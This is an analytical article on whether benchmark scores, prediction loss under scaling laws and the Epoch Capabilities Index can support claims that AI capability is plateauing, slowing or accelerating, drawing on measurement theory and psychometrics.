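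1. To say that capability is slowing is to say that the latest gain in capability was smaller than the one before. That comparison makes sense only if differences in capability have a size, as they do on an interval scale.
2. Benchmark scores put models in order, at best. They do not fix how much capability lies between one score and another.
3. A flattening score is therefore compatible with capability that is slowing, steady or accelerating.

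Step 2 needs the most support, and Vaintrob supports it by pointing to how people build benchmarks. A typical benchmark is a mix of different tasks, scored by the fraction completed. Its designers decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and those choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

A simple example shows how much the shape of a curve can depend on a benchmark's mix of tasks. Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty, and models master one more level every year. From easiest to hardest, Benchmark A has 40, 30, 20 and 10 tasks at each level, and Benchmark B has 10, 20, 30 and 40.

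| Year | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Progress by the same models slows down on A and speeds up on B. Counting levels of difficulty instead gives a steady pace of one level a year, but that pace also depends on a choice, since somebody had to decide where each level ends.

Vaintrob's example is FrontierMath, whose three original tiers contain 300 problems. A model that solves half of them is clearly not halfway to automating mathematics. A sudden jump of 20 percentage points is harder to interpret. The model solved 60 more problems, perhaps because a new way of training made it much better at mathematics, or perhaps because all 60 needed the same skill and it had picked up that one. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so one has to look at which problems the model solved.

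Even the order of models can depend on how a benchmark's parts are weighted. Vaintrob describes one system that solves about 40% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% of the harder Tier 4, and another that solves 60% and 5%, which seemed to her to be roughly the situation with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The second system has the higher combined score unless Tier 4 makes up more than 57% of it.

Vaintrob says she doesn't know how badly existing benchmarks distort progress. Her evidence, which she calls weak, is an impression that jumps and plateaus do not show up on different benchmarks at the same time. She is less worried about measures in natural units, such as the profits an AI agent earns or the length of the tasks it can do.

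Lewis is stricter, and extends the objection to task lengths and the Epoch Capabilities Index. He separates two relationships, one between the score and what the test measures, and one between what the test measures and what people care about. Approximate relationships are enough for ranking. If I get six out of ten mathematics questions right and you get four, I am probably better at mathematics than you, but it would be absurd to conclude that I am 50% better. We could infer the size of a difference from the scores only if both relationships were almost as exact as laws of nature.

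How much value a higher success rate adds depends on the task. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, because a system that sometimes crashes the plane is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and raising it further might matter much less. The same curve of scores would therefore understate late progress for the autopilot and overstate it for scientific breakthroughs.

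I find the argument convincing as far as it goes.

The same problem applies to claims of acceleration. Stanford HAI's statement that AI capability "is not plateauing" requires only an ordering in which newer models beat older ones, but its next sentence, "It is accelerating", requires an interval scale.

### What a change of unit cannot remove

Some plateau claims escape the argument. This is an inference from the definition of a limit, not a point that Vaintrob or Lewis make.

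Let m(t) be the best performance that any language model has reached by time t, in any unit, and let g be a continuous, order-preserving conversion to another unit. Suppose that some conceivable level of performance, M, is higher than any model will ever reach. Then m(t) is always below M, so g(m(t)) is always below g(M). As with percentage scores, a record that never falls and has an upper bound must have a limit, so this record has one in both units. If the limit is L in the old unit, it is g(L) in the new one.

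For example, suppose scores on a well-made test rise towards a limit of 80%. The odds then approach 4, the log-odds approach 1.39, and the chance of three right answers in a row approaches 51%. The curves have different shapes, but they all level off.

The proof fails if the limit is the edge of the scale. No score lies above 100%, so there is no M, and g can grow without bound as scores approach the edge, as log-odds do. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones, has to move scores slightly away from 0 and 100 before taking log-odds, which are infinite at those values. A change of unit can also create a limit. If a number of hours h grows without bound, h/(h + 1) approaches 1 but never reaches it.

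An interior plateau, one with conceivable performance above it, is therefore an ordinal claim. Slowing is not, and calculus shows why. The curvature of the rescaled curve is

(g∘m)″ = g″(m)·(m′)² + g′(m)·m″.

The last term has the same sign as m″, the curvature of the original curve. The term before it comes from the curvature of g, the change of unit, and can be large enough to reverse the sign of the total. That term is zero for every curve only if g″ is zero, which makes g a straight line, the kind of change that an interval scale permits. It is also zero wherever m′ is zero, so a curve that is flat in one unit is flat in every smooth unit.

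| Claim | Scale it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The newest model is better than the last one | Ordinal |
| Progress has stopped | Ordinal |
| Language models will never reach level M | Ordinal |
| Progress is slowing, or accelerating | Interval |
| The inflection point was in June 2025 | Interval |
| Capabilities double every 5 to 14 months | Ratio |

The part of the claim that survives a change of unit is that a better system could do something no language model will ever do. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra settled two of 68 open conjectures. If language models never settled more than ten, and an eleventh could be settled, that plateau would remain however the score was rescaled.

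Inferring a limit on capability from this requires two more assumptions. The first is that the plateau is in the interior of the score range, not at an error ceiling like that of SWE-bench Verified. The second is that the score would have risen if ability had. A test with many easy tasks, many very hard ones and none in between will show a flat stretch while models improve across the gap. Along that stretch, the score does not even preserve the order of the models, because models of different ability get the same score.

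### Forecasts and rough comparisons

One objection is that people often want to forecast the score itself, and the right unit for that is the one that predicts best. A company that wants to know what share of its support tickets a model will resolve next year can extrapolate that share without a scale of capability. Similarly, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* considers raw scores, square roots, logarithms, log-odds and ranks as inputs for its predictions.

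*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, acknowledges a similar rival view, that whether a score predicts results in use matters more than whether anyone can interpret it. It replies that such a theory still helps to clarify what one is predicting. Lewis suspects that extrapolating a trend "in its own terms" can be too convenient, because it puts off the question of whether the number means anything. Neither reply refutes the objection for forecasts of scores, but both matter when someone infers from "this score will level off" that "language models will level off", a step that an asymptote claim requires.

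A second objection is that people can compare gaps without measuring them. Lewis grants this, noting that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is clearly larger. This weakens step 1 of the argument, since a claim of slowing requires only that we can rank the gaps, not a full interval scale. Marcus's comparison may therefore be valid, since few people would dispute that GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a bigger improvement than GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo.

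But such judgements soon become difficult. Lewis asks whether the gap in democracy between China and Turkey is larger or smaller than the one between Turkey and Norway, and it is hard to say. Gaps between AI models can be just as hard to compare. Many people were less impressed by the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet the later jump may be twice as large according to the statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If people could reliably compare every pair of gaps, including very small ones, they could construct an interval scale from the comparisons alone, but they usually can't do this in the cases where plateau claims are controversial.

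### Psychometrics and the thermometer

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer. Psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, routinely reports intelligence in units that look evenly spaced, like degrees of temperature. As Lewis describes it, the psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians build the assumption that such traits are quantities into their statistical models instead of testing it. A model that assumes equal intervals will produce a scale with equal intervals whether or not the trait has them.

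Michell also pointed to a paradox. Suppose every question on a test separates people perfectly, so that everyone above a certain ability gets it right and everyone below gets it wrong. Someone who passes the ten easiest questions is then better than someone who passes only nine, but the results don't show by how much. The usual models get their intervals from the gradual rise in success rates with ability, and perfect questions have no gradual rise, so a seemingly better instrument destroys the scale. Lewis suggests that a perfect question may not be a better instrument, because a success rate carries more information than a pass or fail. This resolves the paradox only if the gradual rise reflects ability and not just noise.

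Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal, and that averages and standard deviations were, strictly speaking, out of place on them. But he saw no point in banning them, because they often led to useful results. Lewis explains that they do so because, in a large sample, a difference in averages usually supports a conclusion about order, and most distortions of the scale don't change that conclusion. That defence doesn't help with plateaus, because distorting the scale changes the curvature of a trend.

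*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes starting from a relation that researchers can observe, such as "system A is at least as capable as system B on these tasks", and checking whether it obeys certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C. If the axioms hold, a theorem guarantees that numbers can represent the relation, and stronger axioms justify stronger scales. This would answer Michell's objection, because the scale type would depend on tests that could fail.

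Perrier classifies leaderboards as ordinal scales, training time, energy use and parameter counts as ratio scales, and a hypothetical capability score from item response theory as an interval scale. Item response theory estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Michell's challenge applies directly to the capability score. Perrier also notes that the ordering may be incomplete, because one system can be better at some tasks and worse at others. If so, no single scale of capability exists, not even an ordinal one, and anyone claiming a plateau has to specify which tasks they mean.

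The proposal is an outline, without measurements. By contrast, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions. A model's ability on each scale is estimated from how its success changes as the demand rises, so it does not depend on which other models took the test. The scales have no upper end, which avoids the built-in ceiling of a percentage. But whether going from level 2 to level 3 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4 still depends on how the rubrics define the levels.

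The history of temperature is the best reason to think that such work could succeed. Lewis cites Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, on how scientists got from crude thermometers to a real scale. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, so early instruments had floors and ceilings too. The liquids also expand unevenly, so mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points disagree in between. Theory and instruments slowly improved each other, and thermodynamics finally supplied a definition that does not depend on any liquid. The ratio of two absolute temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other.

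A reader who replied to Lewis doubted that even kelvins are the one correct scale. We could instead count the step from 10 to 100 kelvins as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, and for some purposes that might be better. Kelvins are useful because many physical laws take a simple form in them. For example, the volume of an ideal gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature in kelvins. A unit of AI capability could be justified in the same way, if it made many separate regularities simple at once.

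Lewis is not optimistic. Thermometer readings differed by small distortions, whereas AI progress looks linear on some measures and exponential on others. AI also has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling of water. He does see one regularity that looks fairly lawlike, the relation between the resources used to train a model and the error in its predictions of text.

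## Prediction loss, a defined quantity with a fitted limit

Researchers measure that error as cross-entropy loss. The loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it in advance. If a model gives the next three tokens of a document probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. The average is 1.46 nats per token, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between about 4.3 equally likely tokens, since e^1.46 ≈ 4.3. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

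No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because the preceding words rarely determine what comes next. Suppose a file of coin-toss reports follows "The coin came up" with "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half. The best possible prediction gives each word 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives "heads" 90% and "tails" 10% has an average loss of 1.20. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* states the general rule as an exact identity, in which loss equals the entropy of the text plus the model's reducible error. Entropy is the average loss of a perfect predictor. It depends only on the text, and no model can have a lower average loss. In the coin example, the entropy is 0.69 and the overconfident model's reducible error is 0.51.

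### The scaling law and its limit

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, the irreducible loss, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

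Since α and β are positive, the last two terms shrink towards zero as both N and D grow, so L approaches E without reaching it, and E is a horizontal asymptote in the strict sense. If only N grows and D stays fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β instead. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the refitted law below, a model trained on that much text could not reach a loss below 1.95, however many parameters it had.

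Time is not a variable in the formula. If companies stopped building larger models, the loss would stay above E permanently. Better methods could also make the loss approach E faster without changing E, and Hoffmann and colleagues urge developers to look for methods with larger exponents.

### Two estimates of the floor

Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this number. They didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, which gave them each loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the same formula and got an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the main reason for the difference was that their own optimisation software had stopped too early.

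The table applies both sets of constants to three models with 20 training tokens per parameter. The middle one has the size and training data of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, original fit | Gap to E = 1.69 | Loss, refit | Gap to E = 1.82 |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 0.84 | 2.53 | 0.71 |
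| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 0.23 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.06 |

The third model uses about 200 times as much compute as the second, which in the refit closes about 60% of the gap. With the best split between parameters and data, each halving of the gap takes about 49 times as much compute as the one before.

The first row shows why E is hard to estimate. The two laws predict the same loss for a small model even though their floors are 0.12 apart, because a low floor approached slowly looks much like a high floor approached quickly. Their predictions differ clearly only for much larger models. At a trillion parameters, the original law predicts a loss below the refit's floor, so one training run of that size on the same text would rule out at least one of the two.

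### How well the data determine E

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) suggests that this ambiguity is normal. It reports that the usual procedure returns a single set of constants without revealing others that fit just as well. On four real collections of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme laws that fitted at least as well as the usual procedure's result. The extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation. But on artificial data, where Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove that two laws were both within 1% of the best possible fit, the factor was still about 75 when they extrapolated to 300 times the training range. In a simpler illustration with one input and a deliberately loose tolerance, the acceptable combinations of E, A and α form a long curved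 region, so E can change if the other constants change with it.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the whole Hoffmann dataset well, but that a fit to only the smaller runs predicted the held-out runs less accurately as their compute increased. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that process text and images, found that the exponents were sensitive to moving the floor by 10% and refitting the other parameters.

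Companies can plan training runs without knowing E accurately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and data holds up despite the disputed constants. E does not affect that choice, because adding a constant to every model's loss does not change which model has the lowest loss. The success of scaling laws in planning training runs is therefore little evidence that anyone knows the value of E.

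Measured losses give a more secure upper bound on the floor, E, because it cannot be higher than a loss some model has already reached, unless that model memorised the test text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest loss of 0.638 bits per byte on its own test text, reached by Kimi-K2-Base. It also estimates a floor of 0.593, about 7% below that loss, by extrapolating from publicly released models, but this estimate has all the problems just described.

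### What E depends on

E depends on the text being predicted. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.48 on legal documents and 1.03 on chat logs from a software help channel. Each loss is an upper limit on the floor for that kind of text, so the floor for the code can't be above 0.34. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants imply an E of 1.87. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) estimates a separate floor for each dataset. A developer could probably lower the average loss by adding more code to both the training and the test text, without building a better model.

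The loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A floor of 1.82 nats per token is 2.62 bits per token, or 0.66 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes. If another tokenizer cut the same text into tokens averaging three bytes, the floor would be only 1.36 nats per token, because each token would contain less text to predict. Bits per byte are therefore safer for comparing models with different tokenizers.

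The floor also depends on how much earlier text a model can use. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small models on natural language and found a floor of 3.18 with a context of 50 tokens and 2.80 with a context of 100. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but more context should lower the floor somewhat because it makes the next token easier to predict.

The same paper makes a more basic objection, that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition. A coin has a probability of landing heads, but nobody knows of a true random process that generates English. A model therefore has no true probabilities to match, and E is whatever constant makes a formula fit.

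Some researchers leave E out of the formula, which turns the law into a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a loss that falls towards zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted both versions to six models of different sizes from the public Pythia family. Leaving out the constant nearly halved the estimated exponent and made the fitting error almost ten times as large. However, all six models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so the fitted constant includes the B/D^β term as well as E. The curve would bend even if E were zero, so the better fit does not establish a floor above zero.

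Some alternatives also describe the data better than Hoffmann's formula. In the same paper, flexible regressions with no term for a floor predicted held-out points from the original dataset with about half the squared error. *Skaling* (2026) keeps E but raises the sum of the two shrinking terms to a further power. In far extrapolation, this reduces the error from 9.8 to 1.6 on one set of runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 on another.

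The lowest loss recorded on a fixed text can only fall and can't go below zero, so it must have an asymptote, just as a record percentage must. The value of that asymptote is uncertain, and all estimates of it come from the loss curve itself.

### Why a floor for loss is not a ceiling for ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with the abilities people care about. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%, it goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats. That is less than a tenth of the gap the refit leaves for a trillion-parameter model, and too small a difference for Besiroglu and colleagues to read from the colours in the chart.

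Reaching the floor may also require abilities far above a human's. A document might list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The factors have no entropy once the number is given, because the number determines them, so a perfect predictor would have to factor numbers that no person or computer can factor today. Entropy doesn't depend on how much computation a prediction needs. A model that reached the floor on all human text would be extraordinarily capable, so an asymptote at E gives very little information about where useful abilities stop.

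A model with a low average loss can also do poorly on a particular task, because each task has its own floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* discusses companies that want to automate work with a subjective component. If the required quality corresponds to a loss below the task's floor, scaling cannot achieve it, and the paper recommends leaving the subjective part to people.

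### From smooth loss to sudden success

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these sudden gains come from the metric. Accuracy counts a nearly right answer as wrong, and a smoother metric may show steady improvement in the same models.

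The arithmetic is similar to that in the earlier example of three-question jobs. If a model's loss is ℓ on each token of the right answer, it gives each token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so it produces all k tokens with probability e^(−kℓ). The table halves the loss at every step.

| Loss per token | One-token answer right | Ten-token answer right |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1.000 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.500 | 61% | 0.7% |
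| 0.250 | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.063 | 94% | 54% |
| 0.031 | 97% | 73% |
| 0.016 | 98% | 86% |

If the loss on these answers follows a power law with a floor of zero, every halving takes the same multiple of compute, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis. Plotted on that axis, the ten-token column is an S-curve. It stays near zero over a wide range of compute, steepens until it reaches 1/e, or about 37%, and then levels off towards 100%. Someone who tested only a small and a large model would see a jump. The loss follows the same power law on both sides of the inflection point, and the curve flattens above it because the percentage cannot exceed 100.

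Pass/fail scoring can also create a lower plateau. Suppose the right answer has several acceptable wordings, which keeps the loss from falling below 0.05 nats per token. If the grader accepts only one exact ten-token string, scores would level off at 61%, even if every answer was correct.

Not everyone accepts that emergence is a product of the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues had found no emergent abilities under most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that their threshold for counting an ability as emergent was very strict, and it rejects the claim that emergence "evaporates" under another metric. Later work has also found tasks on which the jump remains when the metric is changed.

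The jump can still matter to someone who needs the whole answer to be right. The metric argument is a stronger reason to be cautious about flat curves, because a score can stay near 0% or 100% while the loss keeps falling at its usual rate.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Even if loss doesn't determine benchmark scores, it can predict them well in practice, but only on some tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had proposed that performance follows a straight line when plotted against an exponential of the validation loss (the loss on text held out of training). The fit was close on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, or rose sharply in an S-curve that would have been hard to extrapolate.

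The choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between models. At the same loss on C4 text, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama did better on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on C4. When the researchers compared models at the same loss on programming code instead, the C4 models did better on CoQA.

Three of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second study gave different results there. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses, and improvement was visible over a wider range. The evidence all comes from two projects, one of which used models of at most a billion parameters, so 39% is not an estimate for frontier models. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make such predictions reliable.

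The sigmoid that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the scores of post-trained models skips the loss and uses pre-training compute directly. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks, and took the 98th percentile of scores as the high end. The formula is

q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + bz))),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. It levels off at y₀ + H, which the fit can place anywhere up to 100%. To test the curve, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted it to each of the first three and checked it against the next.

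On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the old curve too often on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The sigmoid's error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improves the prediction, but less than one might expect from the smoothness of the loss curves.

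This is good evidence about the scores to expect from a given amount of compute, but much weaker evidence about a limit. To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only where the old and new models overlapped in compute, and the asymptote lies beyond that range. They mainly compared the sigmoid with a more flexible curve that also has a built-in upper limit, and they tested no steadily rising curve without one.

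The changes over time are a further reason for caution. In a separate model based on parameter count, the estimated score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% for the earliest releases to 94% for the latest, so treating the early scores as a limit on small models would have been wrong by about 90 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the rise may come from longer training, since, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. Post-training also contributes. Models that have only been pre-trained already score close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on the MATH problems.

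### Intelligence as the logarithm of resources

In February 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This implies severe diminishing returns but no limit, because a logarithm grows without bound, though people sometimes cite the statement as an admission that progress is running into a limit. Altman also gave no unit for intelligence, and without one nobody can check whether the relation is logarithmic.

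The loss can easily be converted into a measure of intelligence that rises without limit as training compute grows. With the best split between parameters and data, the refitted law makes the gap L − E proportional to C^(−0.178), where C is compute. If intelligence is defined as −ln(L − E), it rises by 0.41 with every tenfold increase in compute, while the loss of the same models approaches its floor, E. The conversion can remove the limit because E is the end of the scale, where prediction is perfect, like 100% on a test.

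Nobody has shown that this unit measures intelligence, and it would be hard to use even if it did, because it requires a precise value for E. A model with a loss of 1.81 would have an intelligence of 2.1 under the original estimate of the floor. Under the refitted estimate, that loss is below the floor, so no model could reach it and the unit is undefined.

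## A single number for general capability

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from benchmark scores, so using it doesn't require knowing the entropy of text. The index also has no maximum, so it can't level off merely because models have reached the top of the scale. This makes it a promising vertical axis for claims about language models in general. But a single number can describe general capability only if capability varies mostly along one dimension, so that one model can be ahead of another overall and not just at particular tasks.

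### One axis or many

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as general knowledge and reaction time. Psychologists can therefore summarise much of the difference between people's scores with a single common factor, called g, which IQ tests aim to measure. Similarly, a language model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at programming and science questions too.

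*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave each of 179 models a single capability value and compared the scores it implied with the models' actual scores on 38 benchmarks. The value accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

Some of this agreement would appear even if models had no general ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer language models likewise tend to have more training compute and better data, so they are better at both mathematics and programming whether or not the two skills are related. A harder test of the common factor is whether models from the same period still rank in the same order across benchmarks.

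They do so only roughly. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also discusses an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found that two factors explain most of the variance in benchmark scores. The first is roughly what the ECI measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

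The best models differ in the same way. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a version of the index for software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Which of the two is more capable overall depends on how much weight one chooses to give software engineering.

The weights in the index partly depend on how people package tests. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, its questions would count twice as much, even though every model's answers stayed the same.

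Benchmark totals also hide differences between individual answers. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with identical overall accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. *Messier* itself covers 30 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models equipped with software that lets them act. For each task, it takes the best success rate of any agent available by a given date, then averages these rates within five kinds of work. By 2026, the average was 97% for function calling (choosing and using software tools), 80% for programming and 57% for office and professional work. The programming average had risen by 63 percentage points since 2024. An index built from function-calling tests would therefore have almost no room left to rise, while one built from programming tests would have shown very fast progress.

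Scoring rules account for some of the unevenness. In HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of legal work, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check. Fewer than 0.2% of attempts succeeded, but the average attempt passed 29% of its checks.

Reporting each ability separately avoids having to choose weights. Zhou and colleagues describe each model with a profile on their 18 demand scales. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, it is harder to get ten simple additions all right than to get one right, but it takes no more skill at arithmetic.

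In their example, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same abilities. The system will probably fail because its second ability falls short, and its surplus on the third doesn't help. In a single index, however, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

Profiles can also reveal a plateau that an average would hide. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models gained in quantitative and logical reasoning and in understanding people's minds. If companies stopped making models larger but kept improving their reasoning, the knowledge scales might level off while the others kept rising.

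### How Epoch calculates the index

The ECI relies on item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, came from educational testing. Suppose that one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one. If enough other students have taken both exams, their results show how much harder the second one is, so the two students become comparable. The ECI treats language models as the students and each benchmark as a single exam question with a score between 0 and 1. The formula is

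score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The link function σ is the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. It is the logistic curve again, but with capability instead of time on the horizontal axis. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

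Solving for the gap gives C_m − D_b = ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b, which is the log-odds of the score s divided by the slope α_b. With a slope of 1, the gap is −1 at a score of 27%, 0 at 50%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%.

On such a benchmark, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, going from 50% to 88% takes two more, and going from 88% to 95% takes another one. The 7-point gain from 88% to 95% therefore takes as much capability as the 23-point gain from 27% to 50%.

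All these distances are longer when the slope is shallower. Two benchmarks in the ECI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3), both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them together. In the original paper, a computer adjusted every value until the predicted scores came as close as possible to 1,324 actual scores, which covered less than a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method can place models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests.

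Benchmark scores alone can't determine the zero or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. The original paper set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither choice affects the relative sizes of the gaps between models, but percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary.

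Epoch has since changed the statistical method as well. According to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. It produces a range of plausible values for each model and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others.

To check the method, the original paper's researchers repeated their estimate 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed. The estimated pace of progress at the frontier stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the main estimate of 0.55. They also compared nine benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with ten that companies don't report. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This slightly eases the concern that companies train for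 particular tests, though a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on the current scale since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, so the index shows no sign of a plateau.

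### What fixes the size of a unit

A steady rise of 14 points a year means steady progress only if the ECI is an interval scale. Lewis argues that its intervals come from the link function, not the data.

The original paper tested a different link function, replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two fitted the scores about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the line. With the S-curve, going from 88% to 95% takes about as much added capability as going from 27% to 50%, but with the straight line, the first gain takes less than a third as much as the second.

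Lewis accepts that this makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing every ECI value with the model's rank produces a very similar chart, because the values are fairly evenly spread. The choice matters more when comparing individual models or judging whether the latest steps are smaller than earlier ones.

A more basic problem is that one can rescale capability without changing any of the predicted scores. Let K = e^C and T = e^D. The formula then becomes

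score = K^α/(K^α + T^α),

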